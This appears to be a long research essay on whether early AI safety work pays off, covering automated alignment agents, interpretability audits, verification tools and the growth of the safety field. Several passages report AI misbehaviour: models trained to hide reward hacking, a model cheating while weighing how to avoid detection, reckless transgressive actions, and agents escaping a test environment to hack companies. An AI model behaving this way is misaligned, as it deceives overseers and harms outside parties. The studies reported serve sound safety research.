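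Trammell proposes testing his idea by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Experiments so far suggest that the benefit of adding agents shrinks quickly. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three tasks out of four, but did no better on the fourth, which was AI research. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. It also found a small-scale improvement in parallelization technology from organising agents into cooperating teams. Between 10 and 20 agents, each additional agent raised the score by 1.27% in teams, compared with 0.64% when the agents worked separately.

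Better individual agents can also make the number of agents less important. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had AI agents build whole programs, either alone or with helpers. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers increased the share of hidden tests that the programs passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a lone agent passed 47% of the tests and an agent with helpers passed 77%. But a lone agent reached 75% when its instructions included one extra sentence telling it to probe the original program first. A newer model working alone passed 88%, and helpers added 2 points. All these tasks take hours and are scored automatically, so they are weak evidence about research that takes decades.

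The most encouraging result comes from alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This setup stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 meant it did as well as a model trained with the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

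Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but some of their findings count against this. Agents given no starting direction soon converged on a few kinds of idea, and progress was much faster when each agent started with a different direction. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. When the researchers tried another leading method in Anthropic's production training, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

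The agents also had a score to improve, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI agents to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, chosen partly because public benchmarks already measured them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research people cannot easily grade, AI agents could produce large bodies of evidence containing errors nobody notices. Agents with shared training would also tend to make the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Automation is already recovering time on the sort of work that Soares put among his 900 parallel person-years, but it is still unknown whether it can do so for the other 100.

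### What early failures ruled out

Ord questioned how long the chains of sequential research are. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he compared deep research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish one storey before starting the next, and he agreed that it would be foolish to save all the labour for the final year. But the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most, and he weighed them against the danger of spending the early years on the wrong problem. Those examples probably understate how long science takes, since firms prefer projects that pay soon. The danger of choosing the wrong problem was real, though, as MIRI's history illustrates.

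From 2013 MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would work. In 2017 it began a second, more engineering-focused programme. Soares later described its aim as finding practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment developers use to train neural networks. MIRI (2019) reported that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the second programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they were moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

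The programme's failure ruled out very few ideas, because Soares could not tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff stayed on to try to rescue the programme. MIRI also kept most of this work private by default, a policy it had defended in its *2018 Update* (2018), so outsiders had little chance to diagnose the failure or avoid repeating it.

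MIRI's leaders learned how slowly they were going, and they had time to respond. In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main concern, having grown more pessimistic that technical work would produce results in time. If the same people had started the same project in 2023 and taken as long to lose confidence in it, they would be reaching that point only now. Starting early therefore helps even if the research doesn't require 25-year chains, because failed attempts also take time and an early starter has time for more of them.

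The 2020 verdict applied to the 2017 programme, and MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. Much of that theory concerns idealised agents unlike the neural networks that companies later built, which makes it the best example of early research on systems that were never built. It may still prove useful, since a theory of reasoning need not depend on how the reasoner is built, but so far it has done little to make commercial models safer.

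Some of MIRI's early work was of a different kind. Taylor et al. (2016) asked how to train machine-learning systems to pursue goals with few side effects and no incentive to manipulate or deceive their operators. Companies now test their models for such deception. Safety researchers also helped develop training from human feedback before chatbots were commercially important, and developers went on to use it, though critics count it among the harms of acting early. So some early researchers chose questions that stayed relevant, even when they did not yet know which methods were right.

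### Interpretability as a test

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. It is a good test of the idea of serial time because researchers started this work before today's language models existed, and companies now use the results to audit those models.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, began in the 2010s with networks that recognise images. By 2020 researchers were tracing "circuits", small groups of connected neurons that together detect a feature such as a curve. Even this required sufficiently good networks, because people can make little sense of the parts of a small network that reads handwritten digits but can understand many parts of a larger one that recognises photographs.

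Researchers then moved to language models. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if its calculation stopped at an intermediate layer. But reading neurons one at a time worked badly. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic attributed this to a model's ability to store more concepts than it has neurons, which means a single neuron takes part in many of them. That diagnosis led researchers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first one's activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, which makes each more likely to match one recognisable concept. By 2024 the method worked on a large commercial model, and in 2025 auditors used it to look for a hidden goal in a model.

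In that audit, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. Searching the training data helped the successful teams a great deal, so interpretability accounts for only part of their success.

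Getting from circuits to this audit took about five years, which is longer than Ord's business examples and far shorter than Soares's 25 years. Some of the steps had to come in order, since nobody had a reason to build sparse autoencoders for language models before they suspected that neurons were sharing concepts. But steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, did not depend on sparse autoencoders and developed alongside them. Activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activity in words, could not be built until there were good language models.

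Controlled tests suggest that the tools from the long chain are still of limited use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, using two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model, by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to complete.

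Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some of the easier versions, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the versions that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit anywhere, and one kind of steering reduced overall success to 22.3%. The results were poor partly because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model that often ignored a tool or misread its output. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced the right evidence, the investigator did not always reach the right answer.

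Anthropic's own audits give a more favourable picture. One is its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and found features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". They also used an automated system to sample training transcripts and look for features connected with deception and cheating.

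Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer method that trains Claude to put its internal activity into words. When Mythos Preview cheated on one training task, the method indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English questions in other languages. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

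These are selected cases from a company studying its own models, and they don't show how often the methods miss something. But auditors who see only a model's behaviour would have had trouble establishing any of this, especially when such thoughts don't appear in the model's written reasoning. The early years of interpretability research therefore had some benefit, even though the tools that took longest to develop have not performed best in controlled tests.

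Someone who entered the field in 2023 could skip most of those years only because other people had already done the work. If everyone had waited for ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the steps from circuits to a first audit had then taken the same five years, that audit would be due in late 2027. Better models and larger teams would surely have shortened the wait, but companies would have had much less research to draw on when they examined the models of 2026.

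## The time it takes to build institutions

A method for finding hidden goals in an AI model protects nobody until someone has the job of using it and permission to examine the model. Lead time is the time between deciding to build something, such as an institute or a verification tool, and being able to use it. It can be long even when there is no hard scientific problem to solve. Governments know how to hire staff and pass laws, but they are often slow to do either.

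A body that oversees AI companies needs a mandate, money, staff, access to models, tested methods, and legal powers if it is to compel anyone. Some of the work to get these can overlap. A government can recruit while its parliament debates a bill, and evaluators can practise on public models while they negotiate access to unreleased ones. Other steps must happen in order. An institute can't hire before it has a budget, and a regulator can't fine a company under a law that is not yet in force. As with serial research, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the total time.

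### A fast institute and a slow law

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. In his first progress report, that September, he wrote that the taskforce's parent department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. Eleven weeks later his researchers had a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI, and by the end of October they had 150. On 2 November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

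Going from a budget to a permanent institute took a little over six months, but getting access to models took longer. Leading companies agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release, yet Politico reported the following April that most had still not allowed it. In May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and published its first test results, for five unnamed models. In June, fourteen months after the money was announced, Anthropic confirmed that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The institute has not gained legal powers and still depends on companies' consent.

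The European Union began by writing a law. The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and a draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators spent much of 2023 adding such rules, and they gave the Act final approval in May 2024, three years after the draft. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

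The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, the core of the original draft, were due in August 2026. But the standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would follow to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these duties to as late as December 2027, six years and seven months after the draft.

METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began in 2022 as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It tested GPT-4, with limited access, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and became a separate organisation that December. For nearly three more years, companies decided separately for each model what METR's staff could see.

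In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading AI company to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

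Anthropic gave METR access about a month after Amodei promised it, which was possible only because METR already had four years of experience. If nobody had founded such an organisation before 2026, Amodei could have made the same promise, but Anthropic would have had no organisation to give access to.

In all three cases, funding and the first staff came quickly, at least where trained people were available to hire. Access, standards and legal force took years, so anyone who wants to shorten lead times should start with these, even though a new institute's headcount is easier to see.

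### Tools for an agreed slowdown

If countries agree to slow AI development, each will want proof that the others are complying. The tools for checking compliance are the best current test of the argument about lead time, because people are now asking for them and most do not exist.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI research might soon be automated, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all the leading developers together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory, Jasjeet Sekhon, wrote that people must build the tools "before we need them". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers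 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386.

Estimates of how long that would take had been available for twenty months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, reviews dozens of possible methods. The simplest is to send inspectors to count chips and install cameras, which governments could start at once if the other side let them in. Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing, so Scher and Thiergart favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, without revealing trade secrets to the inspectors.

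| Tool | Estimated lead time | Ready if work began in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Almost none | At once |
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | By August 2027 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | August 2027 to August 2029 |
| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2 to 5 years | August 2028 to August 2031 |
| Chips that can run AI models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | After August 2028 |

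Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, so most of the estimated time is for technical research and development. With ordinary political interest, everything would take longer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives no dates but reaches a compatible conclusion. It describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. These need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government whose accomplices are loyal. The other three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing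 between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined state could probably evade all three until researchers make much more progress.

Progress since then has been modest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters on chips and proof of how a model was trained, were still at the research stage. In June, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a schematic design for a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. In August, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) described the people working on such technology as a small group of engineers.

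Without these tools, governments would have to use cruder ones. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. If that is right, starting late makes an agreement much more expensive and so less likely, though still possible.

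Amodei's proposals of November 2026 need less new technology. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Inspectors inside American companies could check compliance with most of these rules without secure chips.

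Such measures would gain little time. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every small improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it applied throughout.

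Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and no more than 15% of that power could go to making AI more capable. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to build something more durable. Adding secure processors to existing chips would take a year by the most optimistic estimate. All these figures are rough because they come from one group of forecasters, who expect very fast progress and favour a stronger slowdown than Amodei does. But the delays would have to be several times longer to cover the middle of Scher and Thiergart's ranges.

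How much this matters depends on whether a slowdown has to include China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei puts more weight on what democracies can do by themselves, though he also wants to seek agreement with China. If he is right, the important institutions are evaluators and a domestic regulator, which are further along.

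Amodei also argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't count against building the means to slow AI later. The researcher Yonadav Shavit published a design for monitoring large training runs in March 2023. If engineers had begun adding secure processors to chips then, with the political will that Scher and Thiergart assume, working tools would have been ready by early 2026, even by their three-year estimate.

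Those engineers might have built the wrong thing, however. In 2023 the obvious target was one very large training run in one data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to spread a run across, for example, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, and they note that running a finished model can also be dangerous. Nearsightedness is therefore a problem for hardware too. A secure processor is less vulnerable to it than a device built for a single rule, because its owners can update what it checks.

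### The chance of being ready in time

A simple model shows how a late start lowers the odds of being ready before the deadline. Suppose the deadline could arrive at any time, with a constant hazard rate of *h* per year. If a project has a lead time of *L* years and starts after a delay of *d* years, the chance that it is ready first is e^(−*h*(*L* + *d*)).

If the hazard is 10% a year and a project takes five years, starting now gives it a chance of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of finishing in time. Starting in three years lowers that chance to e^(−0.8), or about 45%.

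| Yearly hazard | Lead time | Ready first if started now | Ready first if started in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 90% | 78% |
| 5% | 5 years | 78% | 67% |
| 10% | 2 years | 82% | 61% |
| 10% | 5 years | 61% | 45% |
| 20% | 2 years | 67% | 37% |
| 20% | 5 years | 37% | 20% |
| 40% | 2 years | 45% | 14% |
| 40% | 5 years | 14% | 4% |

The 5% rows are close to Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The 40% rows match Christiano's estimate of perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if that rate continued in later years. On Christiano's odds, a five-year project is unlikely to be ready in time whenever it starts, so people should put most of their effort into projects that take a year or two. Delaying those shorter projects sharply reduces their chance of being ready in time, from 45% to 14%.

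Waiting can still be worthwhile if it improves the design enough. At a 10% hazard, a three-year delay multiplies the chance of being ready by 0.74, whatever the lead time, so the finished institution must be about 1.35 times as likely to work for the delay to break even. If a design drawn up today has a 60% chance of working, the later one needs an 81% chance. At a 5% hazard, it needs only 70%. At a 40% hazard, it would need almost 200%, so no amount of learning could justify the delay.

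The model's weakest assumption is that the hazard is constant. Hardly anyone in 2014 thought that dangerous AI might arrive within a year or two, and it didn't. A five-year project begun in 2014 would have finished in 2019, and one begun in 2017 would have finished in 2022. Both would have been in time, so by this measure the delay would have done no harm, though the earlier project would have had three more years to find its mistakes. A three-year delay beginning in 2023 is much harder to justify. Readiness is also a matter of degree. A chip register without secure processors is still useful, and an institute without legal powers can still find faults that companies agree to fix.

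### Whether a crisis shortens the wait

The time it takes to build institutions may not matter much, because governments move quickly when they are frightened. The British taskforce is good evidence. Ministers had no long-standing plan for an AI institute, yet they created one within a year of ChatGPT's release. Baker and colleagues add that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led to deep and relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals.

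Waiting for a crisis to speed up the building of an institution avoids delay only if the crisis saves at least as much time as the wait took. If a project normally takes five years, someone who waits three years for a crisis must then finish in two to match an early starter. The crisis must also come early enough, and it must not be the disaster that the institution was meant to prevent.

Events in 2026 show which steps fear can speed up. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid development, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development. The employees published their statement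 a week after the disclosure. Amodei cited the breach as one of two reasons for proposing embedded evaluators, and METR's staff had access within three months of the breach.

Policy design also sped up. After the employees' statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week drafting ideas for American rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, and warned that they were less polished than the group's earlier work. Larsen and Dean's more concrete plan followed in November. Verification hardware did not speed up in the same way and was still not ready to deploy by December. Several months is too short to expect a finished device, and the objection's critics argue that this is the problem, because alarm can produce a mandate in days but a secure chip still has to be designed, tested against attacks and manufactured.

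Scher and Thiergart's estimates already include the effect of a crisis, because they assume political will like that of late 2001. Anyone who expects fear to shorten the estimated one to three years to a few months is counting that effect twice.

The Cuban Missile Crisis gives mixed support to the idea that a crisis speeds up agreement. Within ten months, fear had led the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could already verify compliance. The treaty left out underground tests, mainly because the Soviet Union and the two Western powers could not agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes. Governments did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

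Even the British taskforce relied on earlier work. It recruited researchers whom universities and companies had already trained, and one of its first partners was the team that became METR. Years of such work allowed ministers to build an institute in months. A crisis can therefore replace much of the work of persuading governments, but much less of the research and training their new institutions will need.

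### Whether early rules stick

Flynn worries that early lobbying could produce laws that are hard to reverse, and the same worry applies to early institutions. The main example in AI policy is thresholds based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two months later EU negotiators agreed that the law would presume a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25. Compute was an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training and regulators can check it. Using it also exempted small companies without anyone having to judge how dangerous their models were.

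But Scher and Thiergart call compute used in initial training a "highly imperfect proxy for risk". Developers can make a model much more capable after that stage, for example by letting it reason for longer. Training also becomes about three times more efficient each year, according to the estimate they use. At that rate, a developer could now match a model that took 10^25 operations to train in late 2023 with about 4 × 10^23, far below the European threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would cover many harmless models along with the capable ones.

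So far these rules have been easier to change than the objection suggests. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same 10^26 figure as Biden's order. Legislators copy figures from one another, so a rough guess can gain authority because it came first.

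Designers can reduce this danger by fixing the procedure in law and leaving the number adjustable. Amodei's waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, so a weak first federal law would not stop California from passing a stronger one. Larsen and Dean set their cap at 15% of each company's computing power. A percentage should go out of date more slowly than an absolute figure, though better algorithms would still let companies do more with the same share.

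Waiting would not reliably prevent bad rules either. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI in the near future, and complains that nobody has defined what this would mean in practice. Unless people develop workable mechanisms now, he argues, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. The compute thresholds probably arose this way. Politicians wanted rules for general-purpose models within months of ChatGPT's release, and tests of dangerous abilities were too immature to write into law, so they regulated compute, which they could measure.

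## Training people and growing the field

A government can pay for a building or a computing cluster within months, but it can't hire a safety researcher with ten years' experience if nobody was working on safety ten years ago. Much of a recruit's training consists of an experienced researcher looking at their results every week and suggesting what to try next. Most of the people who can do this are earlier recruits, so the number of researchers a field can train this year depends on how many it trained several years ago.

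In late 2025 MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were short of senior staff who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even organisations with money to spare often hired only people who could work independently. A few larger organisations had enough supervisors, but internal bureaucracy limited how many people they could hire.

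### How many people work on AI safety

In 2014 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all AI safety work, spending $1.75 million on it between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By the end of 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, but most were tiny. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

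McAleese (2022) collected some later estimates and made a new one in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published its own estimate in January 2023.

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 researchers | Todd, looking back in 2022 |
| 2020 | About 50 full-time technical researchers | An article in Vox |
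| 2021 | Fewer than 100 full-time technical researchers | A presentation |
| 2022 | About 100 researchers | Todd: ten groups of about ten people |
| 2022 | About 300 technical, 100 policy and other | McAleese: staff at each organisation |
| January 2023 | About 400, three-quarters of them technical | 80,000 Hours: average of three methods |
| September 2025 | About 600 technical, 500 policy and other | Staff at more than 100 organisations |

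The two figures for 2022 depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. 80,000 Hours left out people still in training, and its three methods gave averages of 196, 267 and 580 for technical staff alone. It put the 90% range for the whole field at 200 to 1,000.

The 2025 figures are rough too. They rely on staff pages, LinkedIn and a good deal of guesswork about who works on safety. People in the field pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley was listed with 10 technical researchers but had about 18, and many Chinese groups were missing. But the count also included 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

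Growth rates are more reliable when both figures come from the same person. Todd's estimates of 30 researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022 imply growth of 27% a year. The technical totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which share a method, imply 26%. Some of the second increase comes from groups the earlier count missed, so the real rate may have been lower. Policy work grew much faster, from 100 to 500 people in three years, partly because governments founded AI offices.

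Nobody has published a careful count for 2026. If the whole field kept growing at its 2022–2025 rate of about 40% a year, it would have had roughly 1,500 people by September. In an undated reply to a reader, Todd was confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

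### What training programmes report

MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes do, but the figures are self-reported. The main fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. In May 2026 MATS reported that more than 80% of fellows received a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so most leave with roughly nine to fifteen months of supervised research. By May 2026 the programme had 527 alumni and was moving to three intakes a year.

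In the same announcement, MATS said that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. MATS later reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 were working in the field. This figure may be lower because the newest alumni have had less time to find jobs, rather than because people are leaving.

Clay, an outsider, reached a similar result in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which used LinkedIn profiles to track 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS. About 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, judged by eye which jobs counted, and calls the result directional. The sample also leaves out anyone who did not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who changed careers may be less likely to mention it. About 30 people, or 4.5%, worked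 at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams, which matters to critics who say that the field trained people who then sped those companies up.

These figures don't measure how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 intake and made 126 offers (MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). People who pass such a selective process are able and determined, and many would probably have entered the field another way.

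Alumni's own explanations point to the same problem. In an opt-in survey in 2025, MATS asked what the programme had done for them. Better research or technical skills were mentioned by 32 people, a stronger CV by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. If an organisation can supervise only one more person, a better CV helps decide who gets the job but doesn't add anyone to the field. New skills can, and so can a new organisation. Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors now embedded at OpenAI, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it (MATS).

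### What a late start does to growth

A field that starts with *N* people and grows at a yearly rate *g* has *N*(1 + *g*)^*t* people after *t* years. If it starts *d* years later with the same number of people and the same growth rate, it is smaller by a factor of (1 + *g*)^*d* at every later date. At 25% a year, roughly the rate for technical research, a three-year delay leaves the field about half the size it would otherwise be, because 1.25³ is 1.95.

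Suppose the field starts with 100 people and grows to 745 in nine years. If it had started three years later, it would have 381 people by then. The proportional shortfall in accumulated work is slightly larger. If recruits arrive once a year, the field will have done about 2,580 person-years of work by then with the early start, and about 1,130 with the late one.

The late field could match the early one in size by the ninth year if it grew 40% a year instead of 25%, but it would still be less experienced. Assuming nobody leaves, 244 people in the early field would have at least five years' experience, compared with 140 in the late one. If mentors need five years' experience, the late field would have little more than half as many potential mentors.

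Exponential growth doesn't last forever, though, as Ord noted in his essay for the Global Priorities Project. If the early and late fields eventually level off at the same size, the delay loses only the extra work the early field would have done before the late one caught up. That loss is small if the deadline is fifty years away, but large if the deadline arrives while both fields are still growing.

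### Whether a late starter could catch up

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it assumes constant growth. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI safety attracted far more money and attention, and someone who started then could recruit from a much more interested public. But a field that had started earlier would also have benefited from that interest. The late starter catches up only if the number of newcomers doesn't depend on how many people are already in the field to attract and train them.

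The lasting effect of a late start depends on whether a smaller field attracts fewer new people. Suppose the whole field had started three years later and grown 25% a year, so that it had about 205 people in 2022 instead of 400. The actual field gained 700 people over the next three years. If all 700 would have joined anyway, the late field would have had 905 people in 2025, or 82% of the actual 1,100. If it had instead grown by the same proportion as the actual field, it would have had about 560, or 51%.

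Policy work is probably closer to the first case. Governments could create offices and hire experienced officials even if the field was small. Those officials already had a working knowledge of how agencies and legislatures make decisions. People mostly learn this on the job, and the people MATS interviewed found it the hardest thing to teach.

Some technical work is also easy to staff late. AI companies mostly use engineers they already employ to build safety methods into their products, because the work requires years of experience with large commercial systems. The wider industry has many such engineers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI developers between January 2010 and February 2026.

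Safety research looks closer to the second case. The technical field seems to have grown at about the same rate after 2022 as before, whereas it should have grown much faster if public interest had been the main limit. There was no shortage of beginners either. Safety fellowships, most of them technical, expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, which is several times the number of technical researchers counted the year before and far more than organisations could absorb.

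Mentors are harder to judge. In summer 2023 MATS had 15 mentors for 60 trainees, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). The following winter it had 20 for 63, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. For summer 2026 MATS planned for 100 mentors and 120 trainees. Under that plan, the number of mentors would grow more than sixfold in three years, while the number of trainees would only double.

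This is the best evidence for the catch-up view because it shows that a field can find new supervisors quickly. Some of them, including Hobbhahn, were alumni of the programme. Some senior outsiders also started quickly. Yoshua Bengio founded the research organisation LawZero in 2025, and it was taking MATS fellows a year later.

The number of mentors is a poor measure of mentoring capacity. Several mentors may share one project, while the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS trainees. Many of the new mentors worked at organisations that existed before the boom, such as Anthropic and Redwood Research. If everyone had waited until 2023 to act on AI safety, MATS could still have recruited machine-learning experts who knew how to run an experiment, but hardly anyone who had spent years learning which safety experiments were worth running.

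Recruiting mentors was slower in policy research, despite the influx of officials. In summer 2023, when AI policy was already front-page news, MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. It contacted 25 for its 2024 programmes, and seven more were interested. Both attempts suggest that a field gets attention well before it gains supervisors, though the delay may be closer to two years than ten.

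Organisations lack experienced managers as well as mentors. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues reported that very small safety organisations mainly wanted people who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for people who could manage and expand teams. A late starter might hire managers from other industries, but few people have both management experience and a good understanding of AI safety.

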